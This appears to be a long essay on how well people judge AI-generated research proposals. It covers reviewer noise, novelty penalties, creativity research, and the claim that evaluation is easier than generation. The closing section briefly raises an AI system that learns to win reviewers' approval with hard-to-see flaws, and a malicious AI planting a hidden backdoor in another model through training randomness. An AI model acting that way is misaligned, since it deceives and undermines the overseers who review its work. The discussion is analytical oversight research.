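The gap between people and models is also uncertain. Four proposals still appeared ten times each after the limit. Without them, 52 pairs remain. On those pairs, people agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 is right 62% of the time, so the human lead shrinks from 17 points to about eight.

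Baig and colleagues identified two biases that limit the models' performance, one of which is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. The benchmark averages over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

The other bias is to judge proposals by how well they answer the question that prompted them, although the instructions told both people and models to judge the content instead. When two proposals shared a question, the models based 42% of their written justifications mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions and only 31% of those with a shared one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average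 of 17 points on the shared-question pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs.

### Why agreement is not correctness

TASTE marks a model correct on a pair of proposals when it picks the one that a single researcher preferred. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. In 16 pairs, the other researchers' scores mostly favoured the other proposal, so a model that predicted the majority view would be marked wrong. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so there are no results to show who was right.

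Shared habits could also have raised agreement without improving judgement. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and all had read the same written guidance on what makes a strong proposal. Low agreement doesn't rule out good judgement either, since one researcher in a group may have excellent judgement that the others don't match.

The 77% figure comes from clear cases, but a laboratory with a hundred proposals has to choose among the best few, whose scores are close together. Only 150 of the 1,071 overall scores in TASTE were a 4 or a 5, and the two-point rule excludes every comparison between a 4 and a 5.

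Noise in reviewers' judgments can hide a real difference in quality. Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI proposals with rewritten human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. When reviewers agree this little, an even split is likely whether the AI proposals are as good as the human ones or much worse.

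In a small trial, Baig and colleagues picked two AI proposals out of 40 and slipped them into a real selection meeting for a fellowship programme. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues think this reflects both the quality of the better AI ideas and the limits of a review that lasts half an hour at most.

### The same scientist a few weeks later

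Reviewers disagree partly because each reviewer is inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was a human idea from a recent paper in the participant's field, and it was the same in both rounds. The participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

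The repeated idea's score rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the scientists as a group may not have become more generous. Individual scores changed much more. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that they had changed their mind.

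If scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.59 means a scientist who compared the same two ideas twice would pick the same one about 70% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because each person re-rated only one idea, so some of the consistency may come from people who always score generously. We can't expect reviewers who contradict themselves this often to agree closely with other people.

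The scientists' scores changed between the rounds, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the estimated weight that each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, had in the overall rating. The number of days between ratings, the idea's place in the list and the scientist's seniority did not explain the changes in score either.

These shifts matter to anyone who trains a system on reviewers' scores. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings, then used it to choose new ideas from the same pool. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, which a developer would normally report as progress, but the unchanged idea gained even more. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the first.

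The tuning may still have worked, because the interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45 and includes the original gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy re-rating per person also adds noise, and on average nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both rounds, which would dilute any real improvement. Among ideas that appeared only once, the gain was 0.57 points before correction and a statistically insignificant 0.12 afterwards.

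The experiment exposes a weakness in the usual method, which doesn't have reviewers rate any idea more than once. A developer who compares ratings from different months can't tell whether the generator improved or the reviewers were more generous. Zhang and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. A system tuned to one set of ratings learns the reviewers' lasting priorities along with the quirks of that day's ratings, and further tuning can exaggerate both.

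### Reviewers close to the topic give lower scores

More reviewers and repeated ratings would reduce the noise, but they would not correct errors that depend on what the reviewers know. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues looked for such errors in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the faculty, about a third of whom had published on these diseases. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers worked alone, and reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

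The scores were noisy here too. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation and differences between reviewers for 19%. Some of the 26% would arise by chance, and removing that part leaves about 20%, so a single score has a reliability of about 0.2. If a single score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The averages from two separate panels of four reviewers would therefore correlate at about 0.5, and those from panels of fourteen at almost 0.8. A large panel can give a stable answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

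Boudreau and colleagues measured the "intellectual distance" between each proposal and a reviewer's expertise. A librarian tagged the proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on the reviewer's own papers. Scores rose steadily with distance. After allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers, the most distant reviewers gave scores 0.86 points higher than the closest reviewers did, about a third of the standard deviation of all scores (2.6 points). The organisers assigned proposals at random, so the difference cannot be due to distant reviewers receiving better proposals.

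Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more problems. Anyone can see why a cure for a disease would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed drug never reaches the relevant tissue. If reviewers had been marking down their competitors, they should have reacted unusually strongly to the closest proposals, or senior and junior researchers should have behaved differently. The study found neither pattern. If reviewers less familiar with the topic had been guessing, their scores should have been more scattered, but they were not.

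The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues shows that closer reviewers are harsher, but it doesn't show that they choose better, because nobody observed how good the proposals truly were. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked proposals by the scores of the closest reviewers, each one moved by an average of 32 places out of 150 compared with its rank under the full panel. A random reshuffle would move each proposal by about 50 places. But a ranking from a single expert's scores would differ from a panel's even if the expert had no special knowledge, because one score is noisier than an average of fourteen. Among high-quality proposals, the two rankings moved further apart when they removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, which suggests that the experts were making real distinctions.

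### The penalty for novelty

The same competition offers evidence that reviewers mark down very novel ideas. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. At low levels of novelty, proposals with more new pairs scored higher, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points below the least novel, though a straight line fits this rise and fall only loosely.

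This evidence is weaker than the evidence on distance because an experimenter can randomize which reviewer scores a proposal but not how novel the proposal is. Boudreau and colleagues instead controlled for the author's publication record, the length of the text and the topic, which limited them to 689 scores of proposals from within the school. They concede that very novel proposals may really have lower expected results. Two keywords may never have appeared together because nobody had thought of connecting them, or because they are unrelated.

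Novel work may be worth funding even if reviewers correctly predict poor average results, because a funder may accept many failures for a small chance of a breakthrough. If the reviewers studied by Boudreau and colleagues had recognised that chance, some might have scored the novel proposals very highly, which would have widened the spread of scores. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for conventional ones, and they question whether reviewers can perceive such potential in advance.

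One psychological explanation for the penalty is that people who say they value creativity still unconsciously associate novelty with impracticality and uncertainty (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2012). De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of how AI affects product development. They argue that overloaded evaluators rely more on such mental shortcuts because unusual ideas take more effort to understand. AI generators could therefore strengthen the penalty just by sending reviewers more proposals.

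The order in which reviewers consider questions may also matter. According to research that De Freitas and colleagues describe, evaluators who consider feasibility before novelty select ideas that are more innovative on average but vary less. Starting with novelty lowers the average and increases the variation, which might suit a funder looking for a few exceptional projects and able to tolerate the failures.

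Reviewers who learn what others think can become even more cautious. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2020), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied this in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. They varied whether evaluators saw scores above or below their own. Lower scores influenced evaluators more than scores that were higher by a similar amount. Lane and colleagues conclude that evaluators of early proposals focus more on weaknesses than strengths.

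That result complicates the case for discussion. A partner can correct a misreading, but may also point out a risk that lowers the score of an unusual proposal without improving the judgement. Attention to risks could also have raised agreement in TASTE, because two pairs of researchers who separately look for flaws will often find the same one, and will then agree more closely even if they give it too much weight.

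Funders can add to the problem when they combine scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings. For example, a proposal with scores of 9, 9, 4 and 4 averages 6.5 and loses to one with four 7s, although two reviewers thought it outstanding. A funder could reserve some money for proposals that at least one reviewer rates very highly. This would help ideas that divide reviewers but not ideas that all reviewers mark down, and what Boudreau and colleagues observed is closer to the second case.

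Not every study finds this penalty. In TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, researchers compared pairs of proposals and tended to prefer the one that five AI models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. They also tended to prefer the one the models rated as harder to complete. The researchers may have been reacting against blandness, since all the proposals came from an AI and the instructions they received placed a typical AI idea at the bottom of the scale. The models' novelty ratings are also only a rough substitute for a literature search.

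### When the generator knows more than the reviewer

In the 2024 Stanford comparison, AI proposals scored higher than human ones for novelty, and proposals with higher novelty scores also tended to receive higher overall scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty differently, which may explain why they found a penalty for it instead. They checked each combination of keywords against the published record, while the Stanford reviewers rated how new an idea seemed to them. An idea can seem new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from, as Gupta and Pruthi showed with AI proposals that copied existing methods. The Stanford proposals may also have been only moderately novel, and moderate novelty was not penalized in the medical competition.

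Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the penalty for novelty depends on how far a proposal is from the reviewer's own field, so the effects of novelty and distance should roughly add up. Even a specialist marks down a proposal that breaks with the whole literature. Scoring therefore most favours conventional proposals from fields the reviewer barely knows, because they avoid the novelty penalty and benefit from her leniency. An AI system that has read the literature of every field can produce many such proposals, and training it on reviewers' scores would push it to produce more.

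The harm from this leniency depends on the decision. If all the proposals are equally far from the reviewer's expertise and she misses flaws in them to the same degree, their scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking stays the same. She may still fund a project that doesn't deserve it if she judges the inflated scores against a fixed standard. If she compares a colleague's proposal in her own speciality with an AI proposal from a distant field, the AI's proposal starts with an advantage of up to 0.9 points. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores statistically for distance and for each reviewer's habits. But their correction is based on reviewers who were all accomplished medical researchers, and it may not hold for a reviewer who is much further behind an AI system.

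A weaker reviewer can also overlook a proposal's strengths. Suppose two plans for a deception detector differ only in that one includes a set of false statements that the model believes, to check that the detector responds to lying and not to error. A reviewer who has never considered the difference will see extra work and prefer the plan without it. She can't easily recognise that the generator knew more than she did, because she would need the same knowledge to see why the extra test matters. Boudreau and colleagues raise a related doubt about large panels, since less expert reviewers don't see what experts see and averaging may not make up for it.

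Adding reviewers to a panel can make its decisions worse. Suppose nine reviewers judge independently between two proposals, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority vote will be right about 73% of the time. Suppose instead that the better proposal depends on something most of them don't understand, so each has only a 40% chance of picking it. The majority will then be right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often. Any two reviewers would agree 52% of the time in both cases, so a funder could not tell from their agreement rate which kind of panel it had.

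## Separating the generation of ideas from their criticism

Writers on creativity often advise separating the generation of ideas from their criticism, but they can mean different things by this. Separation in time means producing ideas first and criticising them later, as when a researcher lists twenty possible experiments in the morning and crosses most of them out in the afternoon. Separation between agents means that one person or system produces the ideas and another judges them, as a grant panel judges applications. Separation in skill means that someone can be good at judging ideas without being good at producing them. For example, a referee might reliably spot a bad control group but seldom think of a good experiment.

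An arrangement can have one kind of separation without the others. If one colleague objects to each suggestion as another makes it, they separate the work between agents but not in time. In the 2024 Stanford study, the same model wrote thousands of rough ideas and then ranked them, which separated the work in time but not between agents. Human review of AI proposals always separates the work between agents, and a laboratory can decide whether the reviewer waits until the AI has finished. A reviewer who is weaker than the AI also depends on separation in skill, because she can judge its ideas well only if doing so doesn't require the ability to produce them.

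### Theories of how people generate and evaluate

The advice to generate ideas first and criticise them later comes largely from Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the mid-twentieth century. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, list his rules: aim for quantity, say whatever comes to mind, don't criticise, and build on other people's ideas. The ban on criticism is known as deferral of judgement. Paulus and colleagues explain that people who expect criticism tend to hold ideas back, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension. They also report that common ideas usually come to mind first, so a group that stops to perfect an early idea may never reach the rarer ones.

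In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a theory of creativity modelled on biological evolution. *The Predictive Creative Mind* (Valtulina and de Rooij, 2019) describes its two alternating steps. In "blind variation", a person produces variations on an idea without knowing which will work. In "selective retention", the person keeps those that meet some standard and then varies them again. Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the theory further, used it to explain why even eminent scientists and artists produce many failures along with their successes. Campbell's separation is deeper than Osborn's because it assumes that people can't foresee which variations will work, whereas Osborn asked people to hold back criticism they could have made at once.

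Critics of the theory reply that blind variation would be far too slow for a problem with many possible answers. A chemist doesn't mix substances at random, because she knows from experience which combinations are worth trying. Valtulina and de Rooij favour models in which people predict what kind of idea will work, generate ideas of that kind, and change direction when the results disappoint them. If these models are right, people can't fully postpone evaluation, since they use it to decide what to generate next.

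Ronald Finke and colleagues took a middle position in the Geneplore model (from "generate" and "explore"). People first form rough mental combinations, which Finke called preinventive structures, and then explore them by testing their limits and looking for uses. They repeat the cycle until a result satisfies the problem's constraints. Generation and evaluation are different activities, but people keep switching between them, so the model gives little support for leaving all criticism to the end.

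Kleinmintz, Goldstein and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity*, added outright rejection to this cycle. In their "twofold model", people's evaluation ranges from lenient to strict. People develop moderately unusual ideas further but reject very unusual ones. Strict evaluators reject more of them, so they end up with fewer and less original ideas. Someone could therefore become more creative by learning to judge less harshly, without changing how they generate ideas.

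Kleinmintz and colleagues tested this on 36 musicians trained in improvisation, 40 other musicians and 37 non-musicians. Participants listed unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a cardboard box, and drew as many different pictures as they could from printed circles. The improvisers had more ideas than the other musicians, and more original ones than either group. They also rated other people's most original answers as less strange. Their ratings on a five-point scale were about half a point lower than the non-musicians' and a third of a point lower than the other musicians', though the second difference was only borderline significant. Among the musicians, this leniency statistically accounted for some of the link between improvisation and creativity.

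The experimenters did not assign anyone to learn improvisation, so people who already tolerated strange ideas may have been more likely to take it up. The study found that lenient judges produce more original ideas, but it did not test whether they can tell good original ideas from bad ones, as a reviewer must.

### Criticism during, between and after rounds

The best-known experiments on brainstorming compare groups with people working alone, and don't test deferral of judgement. Osborn claimed that in a group "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" as when working alone. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes the first test of this claim, published by Taylor, Berry and Block in 1958. People brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting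 any repeated idea once. Researchers call these four people a nominal group.

According to Paulus and colleagues, real groups of four tend to produce only about half as many ideas as nominal groups, in which four people work alone and their ideas are pooled. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) identifies having to take turns to speak as the major cause. Both kinds of group were brainstorming, which involves withholding criticism, so the comparison shows that talking in a group reduces the number of ideas but does not test whether withholding criticism helps.

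Experiments that vary the instructions address the question more directly. Paulus and colleagues find better evidence for concentrating on quantity at first than for Osborn's other rules. But asking for quality can help too. *Use a Spoon as a Spade?* (Rataj, Nazareth and van der Velde, 2018) describes several experiments in which people told to be creative had fewer but more original ideas than people told to have as many as possible. Which instruction is better depends partly on the selection that follows, because a long list with a few excellent ideas is worth more than a short list of fairly good ones only if someone can find the excellent ones.

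People also seem to evaluate ideas as they produce them. Valtulina and de Rooij asked 57 students to devise an advertising campaign for a smart backpack. The students wrote down whatever they associated with the product, combined these associations into campaign ideas, and gave reasons for each step they took. Their reasons included many predictions and evaluations, which appeared to drive their decisions to look for new material or keep working with what they had. The students may have evaluated more than usual because they had to give reasons. The study had no group that tried to suppress evaluation, so it can't show whether suppressing it would have helped or hurt.

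Pausing to evaluate ideas can improve the ones that follow. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, which Rataj and colleagues describe, people thought of original uses for everyday objects in two rounds. Between rounds, they either considered how original their own ideas had been or, as a distraction, named typical characteristics of an object. Each person worked on ten problems with each kind of break. Their second-round ideas were more original after evaluation than after the distraction.

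This result supports separating the work into short stages, with criticism informing the next attempt. However, the distraction task may have made evaluation look more helpful than it was, because people who have just listed an object's typical features may find it harder to think of unusual uses for it. An unrelated task, such as mental arithmetic, would have been a fairer comparison.

Other research supports criticism during generation. *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Human Creativity Through Real-Time Evaluative Feedback* argues for it based on an online experiment with 554 people and a larger field study, using an AI system that evaluates people's ideas as they work. In a 2013 study, Sarah Harvey and Chia-Yu Kou observed American healthcare policy groups and found that the groups evaluated ideas throughout their work instead of saving evaluation for the end. Their study shows that experienced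 teams can alternate between generating and evaluating ideas, but not that these teams would have done worse if they had strictly separated the two.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

Generating more ideas is only useful if someone then picks a good one. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared real and nominal groups that both generated ideas and selected the best. Half the groups kept generation and selection strictly separate, and the other half combined them. The nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, but did not make better selections. On average, the ideas groups selected were no better than those they had generated, so they could have done about as well by choosing at random.

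Part of the reason is that people want different things from an idea. Stroebe and colleagues looked back on this research in 2014 and concluded that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A group that has to carry out its choice may be right to prefer feasible ideas, and it has chosen badly only by the standards of an experimenter who wanted originality.

*The Role of Abstraction* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons why selection is hard. Novel ideas tend to be less practical, so a person who wants both qualities has to trade one against the other. People are also more cautious when selecting an idea than when rating it, because selection commits resources.

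Li and colleagues tested whether thinking more abstractly helps people choose creative ideas. They showed 130 adolescents every possible pair of ten ideas from other students and gave them ten seconds per pair to pick the more creative one. Participants who tended to describe actions by their purpose ("getting some exercise") chose ideas that trained raters had scored as more creative than those chosen by participants who described the physical details ("going for a run"). A second study, which put participants into an abstract or concrete frame of mind, gave a similar result. Abstract thinking may not suit the review of research proposals, though, because it draws attention away from details of implementation, which is often where an experiment's flaws are.

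People can also misjudge their own ideas because of how easy they felt to produce. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* (Puente-Díaz, 2023) reviews studies in which people who found it easy to generate ideas rated them more highly than independent judges did. In one study, the people who overrated their ideas most were also worse at picking the best one. In another, people who found the task easy identified more relevant strengths and weaknesses in their ideas, which was associated with better choices. Ease is therefore an unreliable guide, though not always a harmful one, and having someone else choose would remove its influence.

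The timing of a choice also matters. *When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019) reports five experiments in which people ranked their rough ideas by creative potential before developing them. According to ZME Science, people thought of three ideas, ranked them, and then had either a short or a longer time to work on one. Experts' and consumers' ratings of the finished ideas matched the original ranking when time was short, but the idea ranked second tended to turn out best when people had longer.

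A funder who asks for one-paragraph ideas and develops only the favourite might therefore miss better ones. Writing fuller drafts of the top two or three would take a human team weeks, but an AI system can do it quickly, which leaves the reviewer's time as the main constraint.

### Creators and managers as judges

If judging and producing ideas were entirely separate skills, people who produce ideas for a living would have no advantage in judging other people's. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, tested something close to this in the circus industry. He had 339 professionals predict how well new acts would do with the public, and compared their forecasts with the responses of 13,248 audience members. The professionals included 177 creative performers, 120 managers who decide which acts go into shows, and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological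 Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*.

Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that each professional in the study watched ten videos from a collection of more than 150 and predicted how much the audience would like, share and financially support each act. Creators overestimated the success of their own acts but predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, mainly because they recognised novel acts that would become hits. Managers tended to undervalue such acts and favour conventional performances. People with both jobs were more accurate than those who were only managers.

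These results support having one agent generate ideas and another judge them, since creators judged other people's acts better than their own. But they count against using judges who only judge, because the best forecasters in the study were the creator's peers, who regularly produced acts themselves.

It is less clear that the peers' advantage came from skill at producing ideas. According to Lee, most of the managers had once been creators. If being able to create were enough to make someone a good judge, these managers should have kept their advantage after changing jobs. Berg suggests that the manager's role itself may undermine good taste, because creators search for new possibilities before they evaluate them, while managers go straight to comparing an idea with what has worked in the past. Other possible explanations are that the performers who become managers differ from those who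 stay on stage, or that a manager who fills seats for live shows has trouble predicting what people will share online.

To test his explanation, Berg randomly assigned people to one of two tasks in a laboratory experiment. "Creators" generated ideas for new products, while "managers" wrote down criteria for evaluating such ideas. Both groups then ranked four product ideas by how successful they would be with consumers, whose preferences Berg had already measured. The creators were significantly more likely to put the best idea first.

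Random assignment rules out the possibility that creators were better judges to begin with. But the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so creators may have picked it because the exercise made them fonder of novelty, without making them better at telling good novel ideas from bad ones. A version of the experiment in which the most novel idea was a failure would separate the two explanations. Writing down criteria may also have hurt the judgement of the "managers" by tying them to familiar standards. Without a third group that went straight to the ranking, we can't tell how much each exercise affected people's judgement.

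A later summary of the research, in Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*, explains the creators' advantage more cautiously than the first abstract did. It suggests that the advantage may come from their role, which involves both generating and evaluating ideas, while managers only evaluate them. Both abstracts say that creators lost their advantage if their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway. Practice at generating ideas seems to improve judgment less when the feedback has been misleading.

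Berg's work therefore gives some reason to think that judges benefit from recent practice at producing ideas, but it doesn't show that they must be good at it. The laboratory participants did only a brief exercise, which could hardly have made them skilled at producing ideas. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* (Patel, MacPherson and Hoffman, 2025) points out that generating ideas relies on concepts coming to mind from memory, while evaluating them takes deliberate control. If so, one person could be good at evaluating ideas and bad at generating them. People who are good at one could still tend to be good at the other, because both draw on knowledge of the subject.

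### People choosing among an AI system's ideas

A person who evaluates an AI system's ideas may also have to improve on them. *Evaluating AI's Ideas* (DiStefano, Zeitlen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 99 engineering students and 212 psychology students. The students first wrote their own solution to an engineering design problem. They then evaluated ideas that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had generated in advance, and revised their solution. The engineers' solutions were more original and effective, but both groups improved by similar amounts. Psychology students tended to adopt existing ideas, while engineers came up with more novel solutions.

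*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that students' expertise and ability to generate ideas predicted the quality of their revised solutions, but their accuracy in judging the AI's ideas did not. A student could recognise the AI's best idea and still fail to turn it into a better design, or get something useful from an idea she had rated badly.

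This is evidence that judging and producing are separate skills, but not in the way a weaker reviewer would hope. The students who judged well did not revise better, so good judgement helped them little in a task that also required production. Youngblood and colleagues note that the study measured revision instead of selection. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject a proposal might benefit from accurate judgement in a way these students did not. The study may also have found no relationship because its measure of accuracy was too noisy to reveal one.

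Youngblood and colleagues describe a series of collaborative coding experiments in which having an AI instead of a person choose among the outputs did not make the results worse, as long as a person still wrote the instructions. This was true even though AI raters inflated their scores and preferred the AI's own outputs to other work. People seem to have contributed more by deciding what to make than by choosing among the results. Code is relatively easy to run and inspect, so this may not be true of research ideas.

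In *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, Komura and Yamada (2026) looked at which ideas people choose after brainstorming with an AI. Their 148 participants took turns with GPT-4.1 to suggest ways for a city café to increase its sales, with up to 20 ideas each. In one group the AI developed ideas already on the board, in another it tried to introduce new directions, and in a third it switched between the two at random. Participants then picked every idea they would want to adopt.

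People chose more of the AI's ideas when it built on existing ones (6.98 on average) than when it introduced new directions (5.22), and they also trusted it more. The groups did not differ significantly in how many human ideas they chose or how many ideas they chose in total. Across all 5,848 ideas, whether a person or the AI had written an idea made no detectable difference.

Similarity had a larger effect on which ideas people chose. Komura and Yamada used a language model to measure how close in meaning each idea was to the others from the same session. An idea whose average similarity was one standard deviation higher had 1.35 times the odds of being chosen. People chose about 30% of the ideas overall, so this would raise a typical idea's chance from 30% to about 37%. Similarity to the single closest idea had a slightly larger effect.

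Komura and Yamada conclude that people avoid very novel ideas because they are hard to understand, but one of the results they cite for this suggests the opposite. People were less likely to choose an idea the more similar it was to the idea it resembled least. The paper's similarity measures overlap, though, so it is hard to interpret any one of them alone. People also favoured ideas from the top left of the board, where the AI usually started, although they chose without seeing the board. They may have preferred ideas from early in the session, when the most obvious suggestions tend to come up.

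The experiment also can't show whether people chose well, because Komura and Yamada measured which ideas people wanted to adopt, not whether they were creative or would sell more coffee. A developer who used adoption as the measure of success would conclude that the AI should stay close to what people have already suggested. That could be good advice for running a café, but in research a close variant of a familiar idea may teach us very little.

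Youngblood and colleagues report evidence that popular taste can miss good starting points on Artbreeder, a website where people create images by modifying each other's. Across 130,882 chains of modified images, users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular results. The users were choosing what to work on next, which is closer to a research decision than rating a finished picture is. But making a popular image is a very different goal from learning whether a hypothesis is true.

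### From everyday ideas to research proposals

Most of these experiments used tasks that anyone can do, such as finding a new use for a shoe. A participant can produce an idea in seconds, and a rater can quickly see whether it is unusual and whether it would work. A research proposal takes hours to write, and nobody knows whether it will work until someone has tried it. Psychologists who say that people select badly usually mean that people disagree with trained raters. In the Stanford studies, even experts' ratings of proposals barely predicted the results, so agreement with raters would be a poor measure of who selects research ideas well. Berg's circus study is more informative because it used the responses of a real audience.

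Some reasons for deferring judgement also don't apply to an AI generator. It doesn't have to wait its turn to speak, and it can produce a list of ideas without anyone commenting on them. Repetition often limits it, as with the Stanford generator.

Deferring criticism may also come too late for an AI system. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so a system may have learned to avoid strange suggestions before anyone asks it for research ideas. In terms of the twofold model, strict evaluation would already have changed what the generator produces. A laboratory that postpones its own criticism would not recover the ideas that training had made unlikely. None of these studies tested this, but it suggests that findings about people who hold back ideas for fear of criticism may not transfer to AI systems.

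The case for alternating between generation and criticism depends on the criticism being good. The participants in Hao and colleagues' experiment were judging uses for everyday objects, which they understood well. Suppose instead that a reviewer helping an AI system design a deception detector doesn't see why the first draft includes a test with false statements that the model believes. She may tell the system to simplify the plan, and every later draft will leave the test out. If she had waited until the end, she would have seen several complete designs, and a colleague might have noticed why some included the test.

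If reviewers hold back all criticism at first, an AI system can spend a long time elaborating a plan that depends on a dataset that doesn't exist. A laboratory could have people or software check such facts early, and leave judgements about the design until there are several finished proposals to compare. The reviewer would then intervene early only where she is likely to be right. The self-criticising workflow in Saraogi and colleagues' study scored low on novelty, which gives a little support for caution about repeated criticism, though the workflows also differed in other ways.

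Separating the agents will also change reviewers' daily work. Scientists who review each other's proposals usually write proposals of their own, which makes them like Berg's creators. If AI systems take over the writing, those scientists will become more like his managers, most of whom had once been creators but had stopped. Berg's results suggest that they could then get worse at judging unfamiliar ideas, even if they forget nothing they know about the subject.

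As a precaution, reviewers could spend a few minutes sketching their own answer to a research question before they read the AI's. This resembles the exercise Berg gave his laboratory creators, and it might make a reviewer more aware of the choices a proposal involves. It could also make her favour whatever resembles her own sketch. Nobody has tested this with research proposals, and its value probably depends on the capability gap between reviewer and AI. The circus creators judged acts by their peers, and the students judged ideas from a model now several generations old. A reviewer who could never have devised the AI's method may learn from her own attempt how hard the problem is, without becoming any better at telling whether the AI has solved it.

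## Whether judging ideas is easier than producing them

Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could never have found, and a reviewer may be able to recognize a good experiment they could never have devised. Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's research on alignment, based a plan for AI safety on this difference in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields, and probably in alignment research too. If so, people could let AI systems produce most of the research and concentrate on judging it. An earlier post, *Alignment MVP*, described the goal as a "minimal viable product", an AI system that helps people make progress on alignment so that they don't have to solve the whole problem themselves.

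### The evidence that judging is easier

The clearest cases where judging is easier than producing come from computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't find one quickly. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is much easier than drawing one up. Leike also points to sports, where spectators who play badly can still see who is winning, and to consumer products, since almost anyone can compare two smartphones but few people could build one. Companies also spend far less time judging their employees than the employees spend working, which would be pointless if the judgements were random.

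Most of these examples show that judging takes less time than producing, but a weaker reviewer also needs judging to take less skill. Spectators can follow a football match because the rules define what counts as a goal and the scoreboard shows the score. A beginner can see who won a chess game, but often can't tell which of two grandmaster moves was better while the game is still going. A research proposal is like the unfinished game, because nobody has run the experiment yet. It may also resemble a nutritional supplement, one of Leike's own counterexamples. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to test the contents, and many supplements lack the promised benefits or ingredients.

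For research itself, Leike cites an experiment in which two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and that four reviews together take about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Much of that agreement could occur by chance, because both committees reject most papers. If each accepts a quarter of them, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would reject almost half of the papers that the other accepted.

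These reviewers also had finished papers with results, and they agreed with each other more often than the reviewers of proposals in the first Stanford study did. Leike accepts that the NeurIPS result may apply only to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which isn't the same as advancing science.

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, then even without AI, a researcher who solved the problem would be unable to convince the others. But people who judge a colleague's work rely partly on the colleague's honesty. A human proposal may contain mistakes, but its author has seldom chosen it because the mistakes are hard to see. Researchers' ability to judge each other's work therefore doesn't show that they could judge a proposal from a system that has learned to win their approval.

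Judging is sometimes harder than producing. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Leike adds that a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would see nothing wrong with the code. He leaves open how much easier judging is without feedback from the real world. If a program might be dangerous to run, a reviewer can only read it, and she may find it easier to write her own version than to find a hidden flaw.

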